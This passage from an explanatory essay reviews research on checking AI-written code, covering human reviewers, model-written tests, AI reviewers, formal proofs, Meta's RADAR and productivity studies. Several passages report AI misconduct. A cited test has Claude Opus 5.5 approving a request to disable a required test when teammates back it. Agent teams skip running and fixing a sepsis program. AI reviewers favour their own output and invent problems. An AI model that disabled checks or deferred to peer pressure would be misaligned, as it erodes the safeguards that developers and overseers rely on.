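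Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this decline in real projects. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub in 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same period.

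Yu and colleagues consider habit the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents improved. Better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments, and it would leave the approval of human code unchanged. The evidence favours habit, because approval followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than it followed the date. Among people who reviewed code from more than one agent, approval also rose by 9 or 10 percentage points for each of three agents. This doesn't settle the question, because a person's review count also rises over time.

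Errors are harder to catch in large changes because a reviewer has to remember what earlier parts assumed while reading later ones, and at some point there is too much to remember. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) collects developers' complaints, including one about generated pull requests of 1,000 to 2,000 lines and one from a team with 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. In the eye-tracking study, reviewers had up to ten minutes for a file of about 77 lines. At that pace, five pull requests of 495 lines, the median for Claude Code in Kraishan's comparison, would take more than five hours. A reviewer with other work to do will read faster or read less of the code.

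### Does experience protect?

Two studies compare how more and less experienced programmers read code, but their results don't show whether experienced programmers catch more errors. In the Bangladeshi study, more experienced developers were more likely to say they read every line. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an eye-tracking study of 207 people in which novices needed more and longer looks than experts to understand a program.

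In studies that measured accuracy, general experience made little difference. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that years of programming, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions predicted who judged correctly. Zi and colleagues also found no difference by experience, though all of their students were beginners. Mousavi and colleagues found that more experienced developers were more likely to get the harder task working, but even they did not write a secure solution.

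Specific knowledge seems more useful. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, participants with a security background copied 9% of the assistant's outputs on the encryption task, while the others copied 22%. The shares were 7% and 25% on the database task, but there was no real difference on the digital signature task. Only two of the 44 Java developers deliberately raised security with Copilot, and both rated their own security knowledge as high. One got Copilot to correct a dangerous setting. The other received sound advice about storing access tokens but finished the task without following it.

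This fits the order download. The reviewer noticed the cancelled orders because they had worked in customer support, and twenty years of Python experience would not have helped.

### Does relying on a model weaken the skill of checking?

People who let a model write their code may lose the ability to judge it. There is good evidence that they think less while they work. In the experiment by Saghi and colleagues, students who used Copilot spent significantly less time generating ideas and had fewer creative moments, and their solutions to algorithmic tasks were more alike. Several said that working without help had made them engage more deeply with the problem.

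People who engage less may know less about the finished program, and that alone makes checking harder. The Bangladeshi developers, for example, could not find the right file in their own application. But this is different from losing the skill to read programs, and they could probably have learned the application's structure in an afternoon.

There is less evidence on whether using language models weakens people's ability to find errors, and some of it suggests that it does not. How often people used the models did not predict their accuracy in Kaufman and Murali's experiment or in the study of beginners. These are weak tests, because good readers may be more likely to use the tools, which would hide any loss of skill. Zi and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which 20 of 21 novices completed a task with a model's help, and those who had struggled overestimated their own ability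 afterwards. This shows misjudgement during a single session. None of these studies had people work with or without a model for several months and then compared how many errors they could find unaided.

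## Can tools and other models take over the checking?

Software doesn't get tired as human reviewers do. Type checkers and security scanners already do part of the checking, but they miss most errors in what the code does. To catch those errors, a model can write tests or review the change, a program can compare several independent solutions, and a formal proof can show that the code meets a specification. All four methods compare the code with something else, such as tests or a specification, so they miss any mistake that both contain.

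### Tests by the model that wrote the code

In the shop, the model worked out the expected value 3.0 by following its own faulty function, and the test passed. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much this weakens generated tests. Five models wrote ten programs for each task in three sets of Python problems. For each task, the researchers kept the faulty program whose fault was hardest to expose and had the models write tests for it. A test counted as finding the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

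The models' tests found about 14% of the faults when the conversation already contained the faulty program, and 25% when the models saw only the task description in a new conversation. Faulty code in the conversation evidently biases the tests' expected values towards the code's actual behaviour. Models that saw both the description and the code did only 1.9 percentage points better than models that saw the code alone. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to question their own tests afterwards, did not close the gap.

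The tests written from the description did not run noticeably more of the program and often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently, so their advantage probably lay in better expected values. Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, is therefore a poor guide to whether generated tests will find a bug. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for tests generated from faulty code.

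Even the better method missed three faults out of four. The researchers chose hard faults and mostly used small models, so stronger models would do better. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models inputs known to trigger the faults and a description of the correct behaviour, and the models' tests still found at most about 30% of the faults. Generated tests can also reject correct code. In *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), 28 of 100 invalid tests expected behaviour that nobody had requested.

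These results support the rule of writing tests before the code. They also suggest that the tests should come from a separate conversation and that somebody should check the expected values.

### What a shared misunderstanding costs

Suppose agents submit 100 changes, of which 20 are wrong. A checker that catches 80% of wrong changes, whatever the reason they are wrong, lets 4 through. Now suppose the checker shares the agent's misunderstanding in 10 of the 20 and catches none of those. It still catches 80% of the other 10, so 2 more get through, and 12 wrong changes reach customers.

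A second checker of the same kind hardly helps:

| Checks | Wrong changes that get through |
|---|---|
| One independent checker that catches 80% | 4 |
| One checker that shares half of the misunderstandings | 12 |
| Two checkers that share the same half | 10.4 |
| One checker that shares half, then an independent one that catches only 50% | 6 |

The last row is the interesting one. A mediocre check that fails for different reasons is worth more than a second run of a good check that fails for the same ones. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often a model and its checker share a misunderstanding in everyday work.)

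### A model as reviewer

How well a model reviews code depends heavily on the code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six current models short Python and Java programs, some with planted bugs. The models accepted about 1% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When Farrag also asked for an explanation and a fix, the models rejected 5.9% of the correct programs, but their fixes for the buggy programs they rejected passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

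*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), an earlier study using the same programs, reported far worse results for model reviewers. By Farrag's calculation, its older models rejected 60.7% of the correct programs on average when they had to explain and fix. The newer models rejected 20.3% under the original scoring and 5.9% after Farrag corrected the labels. Many of the programs labeled correct had real defects, and one set of tests had never run its assertions, so the benchmark had counted valid rejections as errors.

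Short programs with a complete description are the easy case. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a large web framework. Every patch had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 of them were wrong by stricter standards. The reviewers could read the whole project, run commands and write their own tests. These are the results at the highest effort setting in the study:

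| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 2 | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 | 3 | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28 | 4 | $0.01 |

At the lowest setting, Opus accepted 37 wrong patches, some of them without any intermediate reasoning. More effort helped, but no setting caught much more than half of the wrong patches. About one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests fails the stricter tests. Merging only the patches that Opus accepted at high effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83.3% to 91.2%. That improvement is worth 12 cents, but Opus is not reliable enough to decide alone which patches to merge.

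Running the reviewer again would not have helped much, since Opus gave the same verdict on all 20 patches that it reviewed a second time. It also seemed to have memorized many of Django's official fixes during training. In reviews that relied on a memorized fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in the others, though harder patches might explain part of the difference.

The labels are in serious doubt for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, because the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Accepting some of those patches may have been reasonable. Shen and Zhang also work for a company that makes a tool with model reviewers, although their result is hardly favourable to such tools. Even so, this study seems closer than Farrag's to what reviewers face now. Agents run the tests before they submit a change, so the errors left for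 a reviewer are mostly ones that the tests missed.

### What developers do with the comments

Benchmarks can't show whether review comments are useful at work. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied CodeRabbit, a widely installed AI reviewer, in 239 open-source projects up to September 2025. Of the 31,073 comments that drew a reply, developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. Developers considered 35.8% of the comments about faulty behaviour invalid, for example because the fault did not exist. Comments on style and structure were more often rejected for clashing with the project's own practices. The acceptance rate rose over the two years studied.

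Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* that developers had resolved about 71% of some 53,000 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex. This figure isn't directly comparable with Lin and colleagues' much less favourable one for CodeRabbit, because the two measure different things. More than 90% of CodeRabbit's comments got no reply, and people may be more likely to reply when they disagree, so Lin and colleagues' sample probably contains too many rejections. Cynthia and colleagues mostly counted a comment as resolved when somebody had marked its thread that way on GitHub, which people can do without fixing anything.

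*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer notices that a function accepts −3 as a quantity. Somebody reformats the line, and the comment now counts as outdated although the function behaves the same. A later version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. Another fixes both, and then an edit to a different function causes zero to be accepted again. In histories constructed like this one, a rule that treated outdated comments as resolved was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem was still there. Because the histories were artificial, this figure doesn't estimate the error rate in real projects, but it is a good reason to distrust a vendor's resolution rate.

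None of these figures includes bugs the reviewer did not comment on. About half of the practitioners in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that AI comments missed some important issues, and about as many found the comments too long or complex.

### Biased judges and baseless comments

Models that judge other models' output have known biases. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) asked models to pick the better of two pieces of code and found that commercial models' accuracy differed by 8% to 24% depending on the order in which they saw the two pieces. Developers can reduce this bias by asking twice and reversing the order the second time.

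Models' preference for their own work is harder to remove. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, each model ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of the bias. A model can favour its own text without recognising it, because it will rate highly any answer it would have produced itself. If this carries over to code, a team gains little by hiding which model wrote a change, and more by choosing a reviewing model from a different company. However, Dai and colleagues note that different models often make the same errors.

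An AI reviewer can also invent problems. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that only altered how a program waits for a user's details. The AI reviewer warned that the change was open to SQL injection, although the change contained no database command. The developer has to work out that such a warning, though plausible in general, has no basis in this code.

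HalluJudge, which the team evaluated on projects at the software company Atlassian, gives the comment and the diff to another model. That model looks for evidence in the diff for each claim in the comment, and then rates the comment from 0 (the diff supports everything) to 4 (the diff supports nothing). The best of four ways of prompting it reached an F1 score of 0.85. F1 combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are baseless, and recall is the share of baseless comments that get flagged:

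F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A high F1 requires both high precision, which a tool would lose by flagging everything, and high recall, which it would lose by flagging only the most blatant case. HalluJudge scored 0.85 on both. If 20 of 100 comments were baseless, a tool with those rates would flag 20 comments, 17 of them correctly, and miss 3 baseless ones. Each check cost about one cent on average.

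The tool checks only whether the diff supports a comment, not whether the comment is right or useful. It could mark a true remark about a file outside the diff as unsupported. Its judgements matched the developers' thumbs-up ratings only 67% of the time.

### Comparing several solutions

Taking the most common of several answers fails when that answer is a shared mistake, as it was in the gap-filling problem that Dai and colleagues used. Their remedy, semantic triangulation, is to change the problem until solving it takes a different algorithm, and then to check whether the solutions still agree:

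1. The model writes programs for the original problem, which is to fill the gaps in a text such as `ab??e` so that the letters of `abcde` appear in it in order.
2. It writes programs for a second problem, which is to list every valid way to fill the gaps.
3. It writes programs for a third problem that runs backwards. Given `ab??e` and one filled version, the program lists every text whose letters appear in order and which could have called for that filling.
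4. The tool looks for a listing program and a backward program that agree. For the filled version `abcde`, a correct backward program includes `abcde` in its list. A listing program with the common error would say that no filling works for `abcde`, so the two contradict each other.
5. The tool then uses the listing program that survived to discard wrong solutions to the original problem.

Two programs that work in different ways are unlikely to make matching mistakes, so their agreement is better evidence of correctness than agreement among ten similar programs. On programming contest problems, a successful triangulation raised the probability that the selected program was correct by 16% compared with generated tests and other automatic checks. The tool could pick out a correct program even when the model produced one only 7% of the time. When no programs agree, it selects none.

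Contest problems, however, come with a complete description. If the shop asks for "a function that removes duplicate customers", every variant of the problem starts from that short request, and none covers customers in the same household who share an email address. All the programs could give the same result and still delete a customer who isn't a duplicate.

Kadam compared ten techniques for improving generated code, giving each the same number of model calls. Generating several solutions and ranking them, partly with a static analysis tool, matched or beat a reviewer agent in most comparisons of complexity, security and judged quality. Much of the gain that studies credit to reviewer agents may therefore come from the extra computation. However, on two of the four models, generating more solutions led to less correct code.

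### Proof that code meets a specification

A test tries particular inputs, while a formal proof covers every input that the specification allows. The specification defines, in a precise logical language, what must be true before and after the program runs, and the proof uses the program's text to derive the second condition from the first. A small program checks each step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an unreliable model wrote the proof. This is an advantage over a review comment, which someone has to trust.

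The guarantee extends exactly as far as the specification. (It also assumes that the libraries and the machine behave as the proof supposes.) Take the duplicate customers again, with this specification:

- No two records in the result have the same email address.
- Every record in the result comes from the original list.

Function B, which keeps the oldest record for each address, meets both conditions, and so does a function that always returns an empty list. A third condition, that every address in the original list must appear in the result, rules out the second function. Function B can still be proved to meet all three conditions, even though it deletes the second person in the household.

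A model can write the specification too, but that specification may accept wrong programs. When Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o write specifications for the gap-filling problem, 73% of its attempts accepted the common wrong program along with the right one, because they did not fully check the answer "no solution". In another task, the rules required at least as many black balls as white ones. The model's program always chose equal numbers, and the specification repeated that calculation, so it accepted the wrong program. Newer models would write better specifications, but they would face the same problem whenever the request leaves something out.

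A person therefore has to judge whether the specification matches what the shop wants. The specification is usually shorter than the code, but people can still miss errors in it. An assertion is a small specification, and programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment recognised only about half of the wrong ones.

### Agents that check themselves and each other

Teams already rely on AI to check AI-written code. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. In the survey, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote. The sample is small, and the survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Most of this self-review seems to supplement human review, since 82% said that developers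 still manually review most or all AI code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of AI-written code but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

Another 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what the AI reviewer flags. This catches false alarms but not the errors the reviewer misses, which were far more common in the Django experiment.

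Adding agents can even reduce the amount of checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which one to give up.

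The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent's did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two others. Each coder on a team kept to its own part. The teams ran the finished program on real data less often, noticed less often that it was missing patients, and tried less often to fix it when they did notice. Together these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap was only 3 to 17 points and the three behaviours explained less of it.

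Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document stating what safety meant for the system, and to give one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole and permission to change any file. Human teams also need a specification and someone responsible for the result. The study covers only Claude models and tasks built around a conflict of goals.

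A model reviewer can also be more likely to approve a request it should refuse when more teammates support it. In a test from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 approved a request to disable a required test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked for it, and in 43% to 48% when four or more teammates backed it. Three other models never approved it, so this is a weakness of particular models, and companies can presumably train it away.

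### Tools that help a person judge

Some tools make the judgement easier but leave it to a person. Verifiable literate programming, a method by Yuan and colleagues, for example, turns generated code into structured English. It relies mostly on fixed translation rules, so the description shows what the code does, whereas a model's summary may show what the code was meant to do.

In the researchers' study of failures, the plain description exposed 156 of 191 bugs in code by DeepSeek V4 Flash and 169 of 203 in code by Claude Opus 4.7. In 86% to 91% of these cases, a reader needed only the faulty line of the description and a few lines around it. The bugs that the description didn't expose concerned technical details, such as a library function that doesn't do quite what its name suggests. The tool checks for those with bounded model checking, which searches all possible runs of a program up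 to a certain size and reports any input that breaks a stated property.

A bug counted as "exposed" if two experienced programmers, who had the failed test and the error message in front of them, could see it in the description. A user who doesn't know anything is wrong will notice fewer bugs, so the higher pass rates of the complete tool, which points users to suspicious lines, are better evidence than the bug counts.

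### Full automation or a person?

Meta has the best evidence for automation. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. It sorts each change by who or what made it, then applies fixed rules, a risk score from a model trained on past incidents, a review by a language model and a final round of automatic checks. The language model may approve a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code. For AI-written changes, the source must also have caused no incident in the past 60 days. Riskier changes go to human reviewers.

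Changes that RADAR approved were later reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents in live systems one fiftieth as often. These figures show that a company can let software approve large numbers of changes without a visible rise in harm. They don't show that RADAR reviews better than people do, because it picks the safest changes.

The argument for handing over more of the checking is that human reviewers miss many errors, seem to approve more as they get used to agents, and comment less and less. In a sample of AI projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026 human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes, and to 46% for other changes. An approval from someone who hasn't understood the change does little to check it. Automatic checks cost cents, apply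 the same standard all day, and improve with every new model. A company can also measure how often they fail and adjust them, which few companies do for their human reviewers. On this view, automatic checks should be compared with review by a busy colleague, and a combination of different checks will soon be better, if it isn't already.

One reason to keep a person involved in checking is that they may have information the model wasn't given. The shop's reviewer asked about cancelled orders because of a former job in customer support. The request, code and tests didn't mention them, so a better model with the same material would have had no more reason to ask. Automatic checks can show that the code, tests and specification agree with each other, but somebody still has to know whether they match what the shop wants. When all three come from one model, their agreement is weak evidence that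 they do. A person can also be accountable for the result. In LeadDev's survey, 48% of respondents said that when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and a system merges it, the person who requested the change is accountable, though that person may never have seen the code.

Both arguments seem right, but for different kinds of change. Most of RADAR's safe categories, such as refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), formatting and removing unused code, should leave the program's behaviour as it was. The old version can serve as the oracle, so nobody has to decide what the program should do. A new feature has no old version to compare with. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, says the company already divides its own work roughly like this. Most of its low-risk changes ship without human review, and Gill would send changes to payments, access rights or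 database structure to an engineer who owns that area.

A person who spends ten minutes on the examples, expected values and plain description of a new feature can supply facts that no tool has. This will probably add much more than spending the same time skimming 500 lines of code that have already passed every automatic check.

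## Does checking use up the time saved?

Generated code saves time only if requesting it, checking it and repairing what the check missed take less time in total than writing it by hand. The checking time includes preparation, such as the ten minutes a developer might spend on the examples and expected values of a new feature.

### A small calculation

Suppose one attempt takes g minutes to request and v minutes to check, and succeeds with probability p. A developer who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average, just as a player who wants a six needs six rolls of a die on average. The expected cost in minutes is therefore

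(g + v) ÷ p

Suppose the shop's developer would need 40 minutes to write a certain function by hand. Requesting it takes 3 minutes, checking it takes 12, and 60% of attempts succeed. The expected time is 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25 minutes, which saves 15 minutes. Another function would also take 40 minutes by hand, but it is harder to read, so checking takes 20 minutes, and only half of the attempts succeed. The expected time is then 23 ÷ 0.5 = 46 minutes, so writing the code by hand would be quicker. Faster generation would hardly help, because even if the request took no time, the expected time would still be 40 minutes.

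Checks also miss errors. If the accepted code has a 10% chance of containing an error that later takes 120 minutes to repair, that adds 12 minutes on average.

| | Cost until accepted | Cost with missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Function that is easy to check | 25 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Function that is hard to check | 46 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Writing by hand | 40 minutes | see below |

Handwritten code has errors too, so the comparison should include repair time for both versions. If the developer's own version had a 5% chance of needing the same repair, writing by hand would take 46 minutes on average, and the model would save 9 minutes on the easy function.

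These numbers are invented. The formula also counts only the developer's time, assumes every check takes equally long, and, most importantly, treats attempts as independent, so a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. If the model instead always solves 60% of such tasks and never solves the other 40%, the first attempt still succeeds 60% of the time, but repeating a failed request never helps. A developer who writes the code by hand after one failure then spends 15 + 0.4 × 40 = 31 minutes on average. One who tries up to three times before writing it by hand averages 43 minutes, which is longer than the 40 minutes it takes to write the code by hand from the start.

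In real tasks, some failures are due to chance and others, like Claude Fable 5's on the Ruby on Rails task, recur on every attempt. Giving up early is therefore a sensible habit, though few developers can know in advance which kind of failure they will face.

For narrow, well-defined work, at least one real figure can be compared with p. Meta has a tool that writes routine changes, such as removing unused code, and Adams and colleagues report that 59% of these changes are merged without a person revising them.

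### Trials that measured time

Early experiments mostly found that AI tools saved time. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same task and estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of uncertainty. Another trial found a 56% speedup, but its participants wrote a very basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass, so most of the checking had already been done for them.

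For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, most developers used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported their time, including time spent on changes after a reviewer's comments.

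Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks with AI took 19% longer, so an average two-hour task took about 2 hours and 23 minutes. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The setting was unfavorable to the tools. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for contributions, which made generated code slow to check, and the developers knew the code well enough to write quickly without help. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warn that the result doesn't carry over to other settings or to later models, and the tools they studied are now old. The gap between what the developers believed and what the recordings and time reports showed seems the more lasting finding, because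 many claims about productivity still rest on developers' impressions.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. For the original developers, tasks with AI now took an estimated 18% less time than tasks without it (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

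METR considers these figures unreliable, and its reasons are instructive:

- Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some of the most enthusiastic users stayed out of the trial.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.
- METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove more people away.
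- Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it difficult to say how long a task had taken.

Most of these problems hide the cases where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate, though it calls the data only very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the same data using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, and estimates a speedup of about 20%.

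Developers report much larger gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI. The survey and the trial covered different people, and value is not the same as speed, but the discrepancy is a reason to discount the larger estimates.

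Both trials measured the time spent by the person who wrote the change but not the time spent by reviewers, so they can't show whether AI moves work from authors to reviewers.

### Records from hundreds of firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of everyday work that include reviewers. The data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps firms track their engineering teams, and cover code changes, reviews, calendars and the tickets in which teams record tasks. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at each firm after adoption with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted the tools. This removes trends that affect all firms, but it would be misleading if firms that were about to speed up anyway adopted the tools earlier.

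The paper's August 2026 version covered 718 firms. After adopting coding agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but the number of finished tasks did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Tasks hadn't become larger either, judging by a statistical model's estimates of how long they would take. Employment did not change significantly.

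The November version has data up to August 2026 on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main results for coding agents:

| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Waiting time before a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
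| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |

Firms now need about 19% more pull requests for each finished task. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms also spent 22.7% less labour on coding and 43.4% more on review. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so the extra review may be catching the extra errors. Woodruff reasonably cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the number of reported bugs does not measure outages.

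Other large datasets also show that gains in writing code shrink by the time software is delivered. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers. Commits rose by 180% with AI tools, but releases of new versions rose by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total use of apps did not grow.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by how poorly AI and human work replace each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. In the standard formula for such cases, with equal weights for both inputs, tripling the AI input while human work stays the same raises output by 24%. An unlimited amount of AI input would raise it by 26%. (The equal weights are only for illustration, and the study's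 own model has more stages.)

The limit exists partly because writing code is a minor part of the job. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* puts writing and testing at roughly 25% to 35% of development work. If that share is 30% and AI makes it three times as fast, the whole job takes 80% of the time it used to, and output can rise by 25%. If review was another tenth of the work and now takes 58.5% longer, the gain shrinks to 16%, so checking would cancel about a third of it.

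### Inside two companies

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit spending on the tools, so it was an unusually favourable place to use them.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a factor of about 1.5 to developers' own adoption and use of AI. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, and they can't tell how much of it also came from AI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes made up more of the total, which suggests that developers weren't merely splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained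 at most a fifth of the gain.

The gain was also uneven. Nine months after adoption, the heaviest users produced about three times as many pull requests as they did at the start, while light users gained nothing, though productive people may use the tools more. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022, but 12% and not statistically significant in older ones. Becker and colleagues had also found a slowdown in old code that developers know well.

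The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from a person's first review to merging than other changes by the same author.

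Reverted changes did not become more common, and follow-up fixes showed no sign of a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues point out that both measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Nobody measured what the additional code achieved. The company's spending on Claude Code alone grew from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, the average number of lines in each change that people submitted grew by 105.9% in a year, while the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. Together, these increases amount to about three times as much code per developer. Agents account for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

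Meta built RADAR, which automatically approves low-risk changes, because of this backlog. Changes that RADAR handled spent 35% less time in review than changes that people reviewed. The paper also reports that the time until a change was closed fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a duration can't fall by more than 100%. Presumably, changes that people reviewed took several times as long to close. RADAR's changes were also the simplest, so people might have approved them faster too.

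### What developers say about the effort

Surveys can't measure how long checking takes, but they show where developers find it burdensome. In a Sonar survey of 1,149 developers, 96% did not fully trust generated code to be correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% don't fully trust the code but sometimes commit it unchecked. That may be reasonable for a throwaway script. In the same survey, 38% said generated code takes more effort to review than colleagues' code. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it gains from such answers, but the figures don't look implausible beside the evidence from Jellyfish and Meta.

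Kerner reports that 45% of respondents in the LeadDev survey named review capacity as their biggest bottleneck. Large changes with no author to ask may be part of the reason.

### Bottleneck or transition?

This evidence could mean that review is now the bottleneck and cancels much of the gain, because models produce code faster than people can judge it. It could also mean that today's review burden is temporary and will fall as models make fewer mistakes, tools do more of the checking and companies reorganise their work. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers who studied commits and releases expect AI to ease the bottlenecks as it improves.

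The measured effects have improved over time, which fits badly with the idea that checking is a fixed bottleneck. METR's first trial found a slowdown and its second a probable speedup, among developers who included some of the same people. In Chen and Stratton's paper, the estimated effect on finished tasks grew from indistinguishable from zero to 13.7% within three months, although the set of firms also changed. The company that He and colleagues studied reached its target despite overloaded reviewers by reviewing less. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in open-source projects also tend to be merged faster than human ones. They were smaller on average, which may explain part of the difference, and a change can be merged without anybody reading it closely.

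Review tools have done little to relieve reviewers so far, which fits badly with the idea that the added review burden is temporary. Among the Jellyfish firms, 79.1% had adopted AI review tools, yet review took over 50% longer. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), projects that adopted language models quickly had longer delays where people and AI reviewed together. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews, though overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI. He et al. also found no additional gain for AI users after the release of three stronger models. This result is imprecise because almost everyone used AI by then, and the comparison can't detect an improvement that reached all developers at once.

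In the formula, a better model raises p, so the developer spends less time on failed attempts. But even if every attempt succeeded, the total time would be g + v, not g, because somebody would still have to check each attempt to know that it had succeeded. In the two examples above, a perfect model would reduce the time from 25 to 15 minutes and from 46 to 23. Any further reduction has to come from v, which can fall if code becomes easier to judge or if people have good reason to check less.

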